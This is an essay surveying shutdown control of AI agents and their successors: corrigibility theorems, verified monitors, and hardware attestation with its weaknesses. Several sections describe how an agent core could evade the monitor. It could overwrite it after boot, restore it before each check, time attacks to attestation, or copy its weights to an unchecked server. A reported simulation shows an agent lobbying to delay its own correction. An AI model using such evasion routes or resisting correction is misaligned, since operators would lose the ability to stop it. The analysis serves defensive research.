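In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi tries to prove more about the core. The paper describes a game that an assistant and a human play over many rounds. In each round the assistant can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the assistant off. The assistant's score has five parts, which reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights on these parts differ enough that success at the task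 cannot make up for failing to defer, being dishonest or causing an irreversible effect.

The assistant can also start a new process with the action spawn(θ), where θ is the source code, model weights or prompt that determines how the process behaves. Nayebi counts an assistant as corrigible only if every process it spawns obeys shutdown, leaves the off switch alone, and spawns only processes that do the same. This form of Soares and colleagues' successor condition covers any number of generations.

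In Theorem 3, his main result for many rounds, Nayebi defines the spawn action so that each new process inherits the assistant's values. The theorem therefore does not show that an assistant would choose to pass them on. In the 2026 version of the paper, he adds a penalty for changing the assistant's values but still expects designers to hard-code them in practice. The company's operators don't know whether the successor inherits anything, so the theorem assumes part of what they want to find out.

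Given inheritance, the theorem limits the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible during T rounds (T is now a number of rounds, not a formal system):

Pr(failure) ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

The error term ε combines mistakes in the learned score with mistakes in the assistant's planning. C depends on the safety margins, which measure how far the weights keep the safety parts ahead of everything else. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one round from now relative to the same reward today. If ε is zero, the probability of failure is zero. With any error, the limit quickly becomes useless when γ is small. For γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the sum in brackets is 1,111,111,111, so the formula rules nothing out unless ε × C is below about one in a billion.

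The theorem also forces γ to be small. It requires each of three margins to be larger than 2Rγ/(1 − γ), where R is an upper limit on the score in one round. Let a₁ to a₅ be the five weights in descending order. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is smaller than a₄, the weight on that part. R is larger than 4a₄, because it includes a₄ and the three weights above it. The condition therefore implies

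a₄ > 8a₄γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to 1 − γ > 8γ, or γ < 1/9. Imposing all three margins at once lowers the limit to 1/11. The same definitions appear in the version published in February 2026, so the restriction still applies. An appendix to the longer version gives a limit of up to 1/3, but that figure seems to count only a₄'s own contribution to R and to leave out the larger weights that must stay above it. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards.

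With a discount factor of γ = 1/9, an assistant gives a result two rounds away 1/81 of the weight of an immediate one. Developers who train agents for long tasks commonly use discount factors above 0.9. An agent that designs successors has to plan much further ahead than the theorem allows, unless clipping or some other change extends the theorem. Nayebi says the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models, but they do give precise conditions that corrigible successors would have to satisfy.

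### No test works for every agent

Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker overwrites the inherited values. He proves that no test can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent could ever violate corrigibility.

Nayebi's proof uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will eventually finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and does nothing else unless P finishes, in which case it disables its off switch. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when P finishes, so a test that correctly judged every agent would also solve the halting problem. Nayebi extends the result to show that existing schemes for supervising advanced AI cannot guarantee safety for every agent over an unlimited period. These schemes include debate, in which AI systems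 argue opposing sides before a judge.

It is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, a program that prints one word and exits will clearly finish, even though the halting problem has no general solution. The operators choose the monitor, so they can choose one that is easy to reason about.

For example, suppose a monitor is always in one of two states, "running" or "stopped", and checks repeatedly for a valid stop signal. There are four cases:

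| Current state | Valid signal? | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Running | No | Running |
| Running | Yes | Stopped |
| Stopped | No | Stopped |
| Stopped | Yes | Stopped |

Checking every entry in the table proves that a valid signal always stops the system and that the system then stays stopped, however long the monitor runs. The proof for a real monitor is longer because the monitor must also check signatures and keep time. The proof can treat whatever the core sends to the monitor as arbitrary input, so it holds for every core, including one that is secretly running P, and nobody has to predict what the core will do.

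The halting problem concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle someone could check them all. A monitor with 20 bits of memory has about a million states, which a computer can easily check, but a core with a gigabyte has 2 to the power of eight billion, far too many to list. Verification tools use cleverer methods than listing states, but larger systems are still much harder to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, mention seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of its properties, as something achieved only "with gargantuan effort".

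### Looking a limited distance ahead

Nayebi's other response to the halting problem is to test only whether the agent will violate corrigibility within a chosen number of steps, H. He argues that a computer can do this in a reasonable time by simulating the agent repeatedly and estimating how often it misbehaves. The time needed grows polynomially with the size of the agent and environment. The test can also keep the model weights and user data private. In the longer version of the paper, he considers the method practical for horizons of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a length he compares to that of existing adversarial tests.

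Nayebi's procedure would pass an agent that cooperates for all H steps of the horizon and disables its off switch on the next one. It also passes any agent whose estimated rate of violations is below one quarter, even though Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of a violation within the horizon. An agent that resisted shutdown in one run out of ten would probably pass. A stricter threshold would catch that agent, but no amount of sampling can distinguish a probability of zero from a tiny one.

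The company could still run a test like this on each new core before admitting it, and the test might well catch crude failures. But it would be a poor replacement for the monitor, because the proof about the monitor holds for any length of time.

### The attestation argument and its premises

The case for the company's procedure depends on five premises:

- The monitor is correct. If it runs as written and receives an authorised stop signal, it cuts off the core.
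- The code running as the monitor is the code that people verified.
- The monitor mediates the core, meaning that the core can act or draw on resources only through a path the monitor can cut.
- The stop signal reaches the monitor.
- Every successor has to pass the same check before it gets anything to work with.

If all five hold, the operators can stop any generation. The argument is by induction on generations. Call a generation "controlled" if it runs the verified monitor, the monitor mediates its core, and it can launch successors only through the check. People set up generation 0 and make sure it is controlled.

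Now suppose that generation n is controlled. Anything it launches must go through the check, so generation n + 1 gets its permissions only if the verifier finds the approved hashes for the firmware, kernel and monitor. Assume that a match means the verified monitor is running, that people have shown that this combination of firmware, kernel, monitor and hardware mediates any core it is given, and that the combination allows further launches only through the check. Then generation n + 1 is controlled too, and so is every generation after it. If the operators send a stop signal and it arrives, a correct monitor will stop the core.

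The argument depends on the verifier staying the same, or at least under human control, but not on any core's goals or what it can prove. If the agent could also replace the verifier, somebody would have to show that each new verifier would accept only safe successors, and the problem of self-trust would return. For this harder case, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) extended a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs) so that people could use it to verify a system that replaces itself, including its replacement mechanism, while always keeping some safety property. Their method needs stronger mathematical assumptions than the system it reasons about. The company avoids the self-trust problem by leaving the verifier unchanged.

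Attestation most directly supports the premise about which code is running, although a quote is better evidence of what was loaded at start-up than of what is in memory an hour later.

The quote is also partial evidence of mediation, because it can show that the server started with the approved kernel and settings. Before approving the hashes, people still have to determine by analysis and testing whether that configuration gives the monitor control over every path.

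Attestation does not show that the monitor is correct, and it does little to show that the stop signal will arrive, since the core might cut the connection just after passing a check. The company's expiring permissions in effect replace the assumption that the signal arrives with the assumption that a timer or broker will cut off permissions that are not renewed.

The operators can only partly guarantee the last premise, because they can make the check hard to avoid but not impossible. If generation n copies its weights to a rented server and never asks for the company's permissions, the induction doesn't cover the copy or anything the copy builds. The spawn action plays the same role in Nayebi's theorem, but there the rules of the game guarantee it, since an assistant can create a new agent only through that action, which copies the assistant's values.

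### Small risks over many generations

An induction with true premises works for any number of generations, but the operators can never be completely sure of the premises. Suppose that some premise fails in each generation with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The probability that all of them hold for 50 generations is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

so there is about a 40% chance of at least one failure. To reduce that to 1%, the company would need a failure probability of about 0.0002 per generation, or 1 in 5,000.

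It is reasonable to assume that failures in different generations are independent for some kinds of failure, such as an engineer connecting a new server to the wrong network, but not for flaws in the monitor, since every successor runs the same monitor code. If there is a 1% chance that the original verification missed a serious flaw, that chance is still 1% after 50 generations. But if the flaw exists, all 50 generations have it, and an agent that discovers it could exploit it at any time. Operators who reuse one monitor therefore have good reason to put a lot of effort into the first verification.

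The total also depends on what the verifier compares. If each generation certified the next, one bad generation could approve another, and the fiftieth would be sound only if all the earlier checks had worked. At the same failure rate, the chance of that is about 60%. The company's verifier instead compares every successor with the same reference value, so a failure in generation 20 need not affect generation 21, and the fiftieth generation has a 99% chance of being sound. This advantage disappears if an unsound generation 20 launches successors where nobody checks them or tampers with the verifier.

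### Making the agent want to keep the monitor

Some researchers think shutdown has to rest on the agent's own incentives. Soares and colleagues argued that a sufficiently clever system might get around any restraint it wanted to escape. Koen Holtman, in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues more specifically that designers can fairly easily protect the off switch of a self-driving car because they know everything the car can move and can keep the switch out of its reach. But an advanced agent with an internet connection can build or take control of new equipment, so its designers don't know everything it could move.

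He illustrates the incentive problem with a simulated car factory. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars worth 2 points each or ten electric cars worth 1 point each. After six steps, people press a button that makes petrol cars worth −2, and the agent switches to electric ones. Its score drops from 20 points a step to 10. The agent can delay the press by lobbying, which reduces its output by one car per step, and it does so. In simulations where one round of lobbying delayed the press by 1.5 steps or more, nobody pressed the button during the 25-step run.

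The lobbying stops if an electric car is worth 2 points after the press, because income then stays at 20. At 2.5 points, the agent lobbies for an earlier press instead. The designers would have to find the exact balancing value in advance, and a real agent's situation would be far more complicated than a car factory. Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, Holtman has the agent calculate the value at the moment of the press. He adds this calculation to the agent as a safety layer and proves that, under his assumptions, the agent has an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. His model treats actuators, sub-agents and successors as ordinary parts of the world that the agent can affect, so the result also covers successors the agent builds.

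Other work supports the idea that a well-designed agent would keep its goals. Everitt (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function. But if that function is wrong, the agent would have a reason to preserve the error. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses the more unusual approach of making shutdown the AI's primary goal. This departs from Soares and colleagues' condition that the agent should have no reason to cause its own shutdown, and it would help with successors only if they received the same goal.

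### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that training can make bad behaviour less likely but cannot rule it out, and that an adversary will find whatever remains. They want computers whose hardware will not run unapproved software. The software would be proof-carrying code, which comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated specification, and the hardware would check the proof before running the program. An AI system could write the code and the proof, but not the proof-checker, and humans would control the specification.

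The scheme relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, written in only 300 lines of Python. However intelligent the agent is, it cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement. If every machine that could host a successor enforced the rule, the operators would not need the builder's cooperation. The builder also would not have to prove anything about its successor's future proofs, because the hardware would check each generation separately.

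Measured boot with attestation checks whether a program is identical to an approved one. Proof-carrying code would be more flexible, since it would allow any program proved to have the required property. When the monitor needs an update, the agent could supply the new version with a proof, and people would have to approve only the specification and the checker.

The scheme is much further from practical use for the core. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro expected that powerful proof-carrying programs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They hoped that AI tools could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. AI systems have since become much better at formal proof, but a proof also needs a precise specification. That is much easier to write for a shutdown monitor than for a harmless agent, which nobody has formally defined.

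### How each side answers the other

Holtman's concern about new equipment applies to enforcement because a proof covers a mathematical model of the hardware, and an agent may be able to do things to the real device that the model leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge much of this. They list as unsolved the problem of proving that a device will detect every physically possible form of tampering, and they describe an attack in which a hidden capacitor on a chip slowly charges and then opens a back door. They also want the rule to apply to all sufficiently powerful hardware worldwide, which would require laws and industry standards as well as engineering.

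Supporters of attestation reply to those who rely on incentives that a system can be safe without anybody having grounds for confidence in it. Holtman's proof covers an agent that maximises a known reward function and has his safety layer attached. Developers train current models on examples and cannot read an exact reward function out of the weights, so operators cannot directly confirm that a given successor meets his conditions, though they can compare a hash. Holtman also limits his result to universes that are not hostile, and leaves open how to make an agent fail gracefully after a successful attack on its safety layer.

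I think the enforcement side has the better argument about the monitor's identity, and the incentive side about mediation. Checking that the approved code is present is a narrow task that hardware can do without any theory of the agent's goals. Checking that the core has no other way to act is open-ended, and much harder if the core is looking for one. Carey's suggestion of a small incentive to keep the shutdown module would therefore be useful even with attestation, because it would make the core less likely to search for gaps in the operators' analysis.

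## Formal analysis and tests of attestation after boot

The argument that operators can stop every generation depends on the verified monitor running whenever the hashes match. Measured boot supports this only at start-up. Suppose the company's second server starts at 9:00 with the approved kernel and monitor. At 9:20 the agent core exploits a flaw in the kernel and overwrites part of the monitor in memory. At 9:30 the server sends a request to renew its permissions, and the TPM signs its registers with a new nonce. Nothing has extended the registers since 9:00, so the quote still matches, and the broker renews the permissions of a successor that may ignore the stop signal.

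Rowe (2016) begins *Principles of Layered Attestation* with the point that measurement can detect corruption but cannot prevent it. A component can start in a good state and become corrupt later, so anyone who relies on a measurement has to consider how old it is. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Measuring the running software repeatedly shortens the gap between measurement and use, but it helps only if the software doing the measuring is sound.

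### The order of the checks

Rowe's example is a network that admits a computer only after a virus scan. An adversary who has infected the computer can hide the infection by corrupting the virus checker, which then reports a clean scan. The adversary can also corrupt the kernel so that it hides the infected folder from an uncorrupted virus checker. The computer therefore has two more components, one that checks the virus checker and one that checks the running kernel. The root of trust measures both at start-up.

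Suppose all the results look good. How much they are worth depends on the order in which the computer produced them:

| Order of the checks | What the adversary has to do |
|---|---|
| Virus checker and kernel, then the scan | Corrupt one of them after its own check and before the scan |
| Kernel, then the scan, then the virus checker | Corrupt the virus checker at any earlier time and restore it after the scan |
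| Virus checker, then the scan, then the kernel | Corrupt the kernel at any earlier time and restore it after the scan |

With the first order, the adversary has to corrupt a component during the attestation. With the other two, the corruption could be months old and the adversary only has to undo it quickly, which Rowe suggests may be easier. For the same reason, the company's server should check the kernel before it hashes the monitor in memory. Otherwise, a corrupt kernel can supply a clean copy of the monitor for the hash and then return to normal before it is checked.

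Rowe's main theorem, which he calls "recent or deep", generalises this. Suppose the system checks each component only after checking everything that this check relies on, meaning the measuring program and whatever gives that program a sound environment. If every result looks good but some component was corrupt when the system checked it, the adversary must have done at least one of two things:

- corrupted something the check relied on, after that thing had passed its own check (a recent corruption)
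- corrupted something a level further down (a deep corruption)

In the proof, a corrupt component can pass its check only if its measuring program, or that program's environment, is corrupt too. The system checked both earlier. If the corrupt one was sound then, the adversary has corrupted it since. If it was already corrupt, it passed its own check, so something beneath it must also have been corrupt.

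The theorem in *Principles of Layered Attestation* assumes that a sound measuring program in a sound environment always tells good components from bad ones. Real measuring programs are less accurate, because a hash check rejects harmless changes and a program that inspects only some of a component's data can miss a corruption. Rowe therefore regards his results as the strongest conclusions anyone could expect from a measurement system.

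The verifier also needs evidence that the checks happened in the right order. Rowe shows that TPM quotes do not always provide this evidence, especially if an adversary can corrupt the components that send measurements to the TPM. He gives a method for combining results into quotes and proves, under some assumptions about the sound components, that the method leaves the adversary with the same two options. *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020), which concerns Copland, a language for writing such protocols, treats executing them in the written order as a critical property.

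### Recording changes between checks

Even if the server orders its checks well, the agent could tamper with the monitor between checks and restore it before the next one. Suppose the server checks the monitor every 15 seconds and the agent disables it for 3 seconds at a time. If the agent cannot tell when checks occur, each episode has about a 20% chance of overlapping a check, and ten episodes have about an 89% chance of at least one detection. If the agent can tell that a check is coming, it can restore the monitor first, which reduces the chance of detection to almost zero.

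De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, studied this problem on small embedded devices. In one of their examples, malware on a network of sensors that measure a city's energy use could send false readings for weeks and reinstall the approved software just before each check. Checking at unpredictable times would not help, because the malware can watch the connection over which the request for a check arrives.

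The security definition is a game. The verifier picks a starting time, and the adversary takes control of all the device's software. Later, the verifier sends a challenge. The adversary wins if the verifier accepts the response even though the device's program memory differed from the approved contents at any moment since the starting time.

Very frequent checks could in theory win this game, but they cost too much. Suppose the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to infect the device, do its work and erase itself. The gap between checks must then be shorter than a million cycles. Checking 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million cycles, so the share of time left for the device's real job is less than

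1 / (1 + 3.6) ≈ 21.7%

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues instead added a small circuit that watches for writes to program memory. The circuit stores the time of the latest write in a location that software cannot change, and the attestation covers that location too. The verifier compares the stored time with that of the last authorised update. Malware cannot erase itself unnoticed, because erasing code is also a write. A second version, for devices without a reliable clock, stores a challenge from the verifier in place of the time. They proved that both designs meet the definition and verified the circuits with a model checker, a program that examines every state a circuit can reach.

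This works on microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, which run code directly from program memory. It does not detect changes to data, and it excludes physical attacks on the hardware. A server constantly loads new code into ordinary memory, so a record of the last write would nearly always show a recent change. A shutdown monitor might fit on its own microcontroller, much as the timer in CIDER did, though nobody appears to have built one with such a circuit. The circuit would let operators confirm that nobody had changed the monitor's code, even for a moment, since they installed it.

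### A message filter designed for attestation

In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz, Rowe and colleagues (2026) applied Rowe's ordering to an ordinary Linux computer. Their test system passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. An intake program receives each message, a second program rewrites its headers, a third decides whether it may leave, and a fourth sends it. No message should skip a stage, and the rewriting and filtering programs should follow authorised settings files.

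They also treat attestation as a game. The adversary can corrupt, replace or restore components, and the attestation system can measure them and combine the results. The adversary wins if the verifier approves the machine while it is corrupt. An attestation system that never approves anything always wins, and so does any attestation system on a machine that nobody can corrupt. To make a useful claim, the designers have to say which adversaries they expect to beat.

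Five maxims guided the design:

1. *Limit interactions, so that the attested property depends on a few parts that the system can measure.* The team used SELinux, a Linux access-control system that can restrict each program to particular files and other programs, even if an administrator runs it.
2. *Check long-running programs repeatedly if they handle untrusted input, or use short-lived ones.* The test system starts new processes for every message, so a malicious message cannot corrupt the handling of the next one. The kernel has to keep running, so the system checks it repeatedly.
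3. *Do not rely on secrets that a brief corruption could reveal.* The adversary would still know the secret after the corruption had ended.
4. *Make each report show that it came from uncorrupted attestation software after a trustworthy start-up.*
5. *Check lower layers before the components that depend on them, and avoid circular dependencies.*

A shutdown monitor falls under the second maxim, since it runs for a long time beside a core that may send it any message. The company could have the monitor start a new process to examine each apparent stop signal, so that a malicious message would be less likely to corrupt the main program. The company would still need to check the main program repeatedly.

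### A signing key that depends on the start-up

In the company's procedure, the verifier reads register values from a quote and decides whether they are acceptable. Thomas and colleagues had the TPM enforce part of this decision. The key that signs their attestation reports is readable only inside the TPM, which will use it only while five registers hold approved values. These registers cover the bootloader, the kernel, the start-up settings and the policies for SELinux and IMA. IMA, the Integrity Measurement Architecture, is part of Linux and hashes files when programs use them. In this system it also blocks any protected program whose hash is wrong.

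If the adversary starts the machine with an altered kernel, the TPM will not sign the report, so a valid signature is itself evidence of an approved start-up. To use this with successors, the company would have to keep the agent core's hash out of those five registers, because otherwise every new core would make the key unusable.

The TPM also needs a way to identify which program is requesting a signature, since any program could otherwise have it sign false results. TPM commands can carry a label, called a locality, that indicates where they came from. The team wanted the kernel to reserve one locality for the signing program, but Linux has no standard way to do this.

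The design instead relies on keeping the encrypted signing key secret. The machine stores this key inside a second layer of encryption. During start-up, a script has the TPM remove the outer layer and writes the result to a file that only the signing program may read. The script then extends a register so that the TPM will not remove the outer layer again until the machine restarts. The signing program must present the file's contents with every request.

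This breaks the third maxim because an adversary who briefly corrupts the kernel can copy the file, repair the kernel and then have the TPM sign false reports. Thomas and colleagues call the arrangement a stopgap and recommend that Linux support localities properly.

### Speed and attack tests

The prototype ran on a four-core Intel desktop. Without attestation, it processed 84,060 requests in ten minutes. With attestation every 15 seconds, it processed 82,956, or 1.3% fewer. Compiling the Linux kernel took 2.3% longer, and creating processes took about 4% longer. A web server handled about 2% fewer requests according to the raw figures, although the paper's summary column gives 0.7%.

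Attestation took an average of 5.48 seconds over 100 runs, including 5.05 seconds to check the kernel. With one attestation every 15 seconds, the computer spends more than a third of its time on attestation. If an adversary corrupts part of the kernel just after the program has inspected it, around 20 seconds could pass before the verifier receives a report that shows the corruption. That delay would be acceptable for many uses, but a successor could copy a lot of data in that time.

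Thomas and colleagues used a software emulator instead of a physical TPM to make development easier. Their tests therefore show that the steps work together, but not that a chip would protect the signing key. A physical TPM might also take longer to sign, although signing was at most a small part of the 5.48 seconds.

They attacked each layer above the hardware:

- They changed each item that the machine measures at start-up, one at a time. The machine refused access to the signing key every time.
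- They loaded a ready-made malicious module into the running kernel. The next kernel check detected it.
- They replaced the SELinux policy while the kernel was corrupt. The separate check of that policy detected the change.
- They swapped each of the message-handling programs for a malicious version. Attestation detected every change they left in place, and IMA also stopped altered programs from starting.
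- They tried to replace the attestation programs themselves. IMA prevented this.

They also showed that a corrupt kernel can disable IMA. An adversary could then replace the kernel checker with a dummy that always gives a good result. The prototype has no defence against this, so the team excluded it from the attacks they claim the design can withstand. They argued that forged and replayed reports would fail, but did not test either.

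### Searching for corruption that goes unreported

Because testing covers only the attacks that somebody thinks of, Thomas and colleagues also used software that searches systematically for ways to defeat an attestation. They gave it the order of all the measurements, from start-up onwards, and the dependencies between components. They asked whether the message-handling code could be corrupt when the system measured it and yet no result would reveal a problem. The software tries every way of inserting corruptions and repairs into the sequence and lists those that succeed.

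With an adversary who could corrupt anything at any time, the search found successful attacks, as they expected. They then added restrictions one at a time:

- The adversary cannot corrupt the firmware that takes the first measurement.
- The adversary cannot change the SELinux or IMA policy on a running machine without first corrupting the kernel.
- The adversary cannot corrupt anything during start-up or during an attestation, only before start-up or between the two.
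- A corrupt kernel does not give the kernel checker false data, and the adversary cannot corrupt both the kernel and its checker between start-up and attestation.

With all of these in place, the search found no remaining attacks. Thomas and colleagues say that loosening any of their restrictions on the adversary would let it defeat the attestation. The search covers a model of the system in which a sound measuring program always detects a corrupt target, so it would not reveal a kind of kernel corruption that the real checker overlooks.

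The last restriction is the most artificial. The kernel checker, LKIM, inspects the kernel's code and important data structures, including the table that directs programs' requests to kernel functions, but it gets its information from the kernel it is checking. IMA, which is part of the same kernel, is responsible for ensuring that the right version of LKIM runs. LKIM and IMA therefore depend on each other, which the fifth maxim warns against.

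### Whether an agent core fits the exclusions

Apart from the restriction on changing policies, which SELinux and IMA enforce, the restrictions exclude three kinds of adversary. The first alters the hardware or its firmware, before or after delivery. The second is fast and "attestation-triggered", meaning that it can corrupt a component during an attestation, at a moment chosen to suit the schedule. The third is "attestation-attuned", meaning that it designs its attack around the specific measuring tools. Thomas and colleagues did not have AI adversaries in mind, so any comparison with an agent core is an inference.

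An agent that only runs software on the server cannot alter the server's chips. It might be able to install new firmware, especially if it manages the company's servers, but the company can restrict firmware updates to people, and the exclusion is reasonable if it does.

A fast, well-timed attack is much harder to rule out. Thomas and colleagues reason that corrupting a kernel takes craftsmanship and therefore time. But most of that time goes into finding a flaw and writing the attack, which an agent could do days ahead or on another machine. The prepared attack might then run in a fraction of a second. Because the core shares a server with the attestation software, it may also notice when attestation starts, for instance from the extra processor load. We don't know whether current agents could do all this undetected, but a company shouldn't rely on their being slow.

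An agent could also tailor its attack to the tools. Linux's source code is public, published papers describe the design of LKIM, and an agent that maintains the company's software might be able to read the exact configuration. Of the exclusions, leaving out tailored attacks seems the least suitable for a capable agent.

Thomas and colleagues want the system with the message filter to be sound from the start of an attestation until the sensitive operation that follows, such as sending a message, but operators may need a shutdown monitor at any moment. An agent could restore the monitor for each attestation and disable it afterwards. This wouldn't require corrupting anything during the attestation, so it is not one of the excluded fast attacks. Expiring permissions would not stop it, since the monitor would be sound at every renewal. Preventing it requires protecting the monitor from the core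 continuously or keeping a change record that the core cannot erase.

### Measuring from outside the kernel

Thomas and colleagues recommend running LKIM in a separate virtual machine. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, would let LKIM read the measured machine's kernel memory directly, so a corrupt kernel could no longer feed it false data. An older version of LKIM worked this way on the Xen hypervisor, but few people now run Linux on Xen, so the team used the newer version. They say that running LKIM separately and controlling the signing key better would let them drop the exclusion of attuned adversaries.

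Running the kernel checker in a separate virtual machine would not remove the need to exclude fast attacks. *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System*, a set of slides by Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues about the same project, shows one search in which the kernel checker sits with the hypervisor and the adversary cannot corrupt it. The search still finds three attacks. In the first, the adversary corrupts the kernel after it is checked and before the message-handling code is measured. In the second, the adversary corrupts the program that takes that measurement, after the program is checked and before it takes the measurement. The third involves both corruptions. In Rowe's terms, the separate virtual machine rules out a deep corruption but not the recent ones. The company would also have to trust the hypervisor.

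The team describes, but has not implemented, a similar arrangement for AMD's SEV-SNP. This hardware divides a protected virtual machine into four privilege levels, numbered from 0, the most powerful, to 3. Linux would run at level 2 and LKIM at level 3, able to read the kernel's memory but not change it. Software at level 0 would keep the kernel out of LKIM's memory. A virtual TPM at level 1 would hold the signing key, where neither Linux nor LKIM could reach it. SEV-SNP has no clear way to preserve secrets between launches, so the virtual machine would create new keys each time it started, and the hardware's launch report would certify them.

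*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) describes a working prototype that uses the same privilege levels differently, with the measuring software at level 0 and Linux at level 1. Before Linux lets a program or shared library run, it sends a request to level 0, where the measuring software compares the file's hash with a signed policy and allows or blocks it. The company could use this to stop an altered monitor from starting after boot. But the check depends on Linux sending the request, and a corrupt kernel might not send it. The prototype checks files as they become executable, whereas LKIM looks for corruption in a kernel already running, so a server might need both.

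Someone also has to check the verifier. For a network of several machines, Thomas and colleagues suggest running the verifier on a dedicated computer and restarting it regularly, with an administrator reviewing its configuration each time. After a machine attests successfully, the verifier would issue it a short-lived certificate that the other machines require. These certificates resemble the company's expiring permissions and have the same weakness, since a machine can become corrupt just after receiving one.

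### MITRE's draft framework

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common architecture for repeated attestation on machines with TEEs. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, published the draft with two companies in May 2026. Its contributors include Rowe and two others who co-wrote the message-filter paper. The draft is a specification and reports no tests, so it shows what these specialists think a system should do, but not how well one works.

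The draft separates three kinds of evidence:

| Layer | Question | Main time of checking | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with known-good firmware? | Start-up | Pass or fail |
| Software image | Is the loaded software what the operators intended? | Start-up and whenever a container starts | Pass or fail |
| Running state | Are the kernel and programs still sound and behaving as expected? | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert or fail |

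A machine that fails any active layer loses its trusted status. The server whose monitor the agent altered at 9:20 would pass the first two layers, because the hardware and the files are unchanged. Only the third layer could catch the change. The draft lets operators leave that layer out but requires them to disclose which layers they use.

If a machine sends no evidence for twice the normal interval (two minutes by default), the system records a failure. The draft also recommends releasing decryption keys only after a pass and revoking them after a failure, which it says makes the workload "effectively" inert. Like the company's expiring credentials, revoking the keys would not stop a successor that already has its weights in memory.

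For AI model weights, the draft recommends authenticated encryption, in which decryption fails if anyone has altered the file. Weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and hashing them at every start-up would take too long. The draft also calls for hashes of the files that hold safety settings, such as content filters and system prompts, much as the company hashes the monitor's settings.

The draft also covers an insider who has valid permission to deploy software and uses it to install a compromised version. An AI agent that launches its own successors has similar access. To limit the damage, the platform's vendor in the draft sets the reference values for the kernel and monitoring software, and customers cannot override them. The company's signed list of approved hashes serves the same purpose.

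Many of the limits acknowledged in the draft would matter for a successor. Much AI software uses languages such as Python, which can load or generate code while running, and hashes of program files may miss that code. Operators can watch for unusual behaviour, but an adversary who stays within the normal pattern will not trigger an alert. An adversary with enough privileges can use Linux's debugging features to redirect kernel functions without changing the structures that basic checks cover. Under the draft, operators should either check for such redirection or disclose that they do not.

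It also leaves out attacks that change only a program's data, and gives the example of a flag that records whether a user is an administrator. A shutdown monitor has similar data, including the public key for stop signals and a record of whether a valid signal has arrived. If the core could overwrite either in memory, the monitor might never stop it, even though every hash of the monitor's code would still match.

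## Prototypes and products that attest a safety component around an AI agent

The message filter and MITRE's draft framework deal with computers in general. Since late 2025, several research groups and companies have applied attestation to AI agents, usually with a safety component that runs beside or around the agent. None of these components is a shutdown monitor, and no published test involved a successor. This work is still the closest evidence on whether the company's procedure would work for an AI system.

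### Measuring a guardrail, then loading the agent

A guardrail is software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks any that break a rule. People who use another company's agent online normally have to take that company's word that it runs one. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets users check for themselves. The hardware measures a public safety component, and a private agent loads afterwards:

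1. The developer puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program with public source code. The agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls all have to pass through the wrapper.
2. The wrapper starts in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE, which hashes everything it loads at launch.
3. The developer loads the agent. The enclave does not measure it, so its prompts and other details stay private.
4. A user sends a message x, and the agent produces a response r under the guardrail's supervision. The wrapper has the platform sign a report that contains the launch measurement and Hash(x, r).
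5. The user works out the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with the report. The user also checks the signature and confirms that Hash(x, r) matches the conversation.

The measurement covers a small Linux kernel, the software libraries, the guardrail and the startup script, but not the agent. A single reference value therefore works for any agent, which is what the company needs for its monitor. Each report also refers to a particular response, so a user who receives a response without a valid report knows that something is wrong.

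Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on messaging platforms such as Telegram. One guardrail they tried was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The other was Loki, which checks factual claims against web searches. A local server inside the enclave applied the guardrail to everything that passed between OpenClaw and its language model.

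They then simulated three attacks. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 trials. When they changed a random byte of the signed report, the signature was invalid in all 100 trials. When they changed the response shown to the user, its hash failed to match in all 100 trials.

The ten trials mainly show that the software compares the right things, because a hash does not miss changes at random. Ten trials would be weak evidence for most other kinds of detector, since one that missed a quarter of all changes would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time.

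The enclave slowed the guardrails and the agent's responses by 25% to 38%, because of the extra encryption and network proxies. In one test, the average response took 2.83 seconds instead of 2.05. Producing a signed report took about 100 milliseconds and checking one took 5. The enclave also needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour, more than 18 times the price of one that could run OpenClaw normally. That difference would matter little for a successor with its own GPUs, which cost far more than either server.

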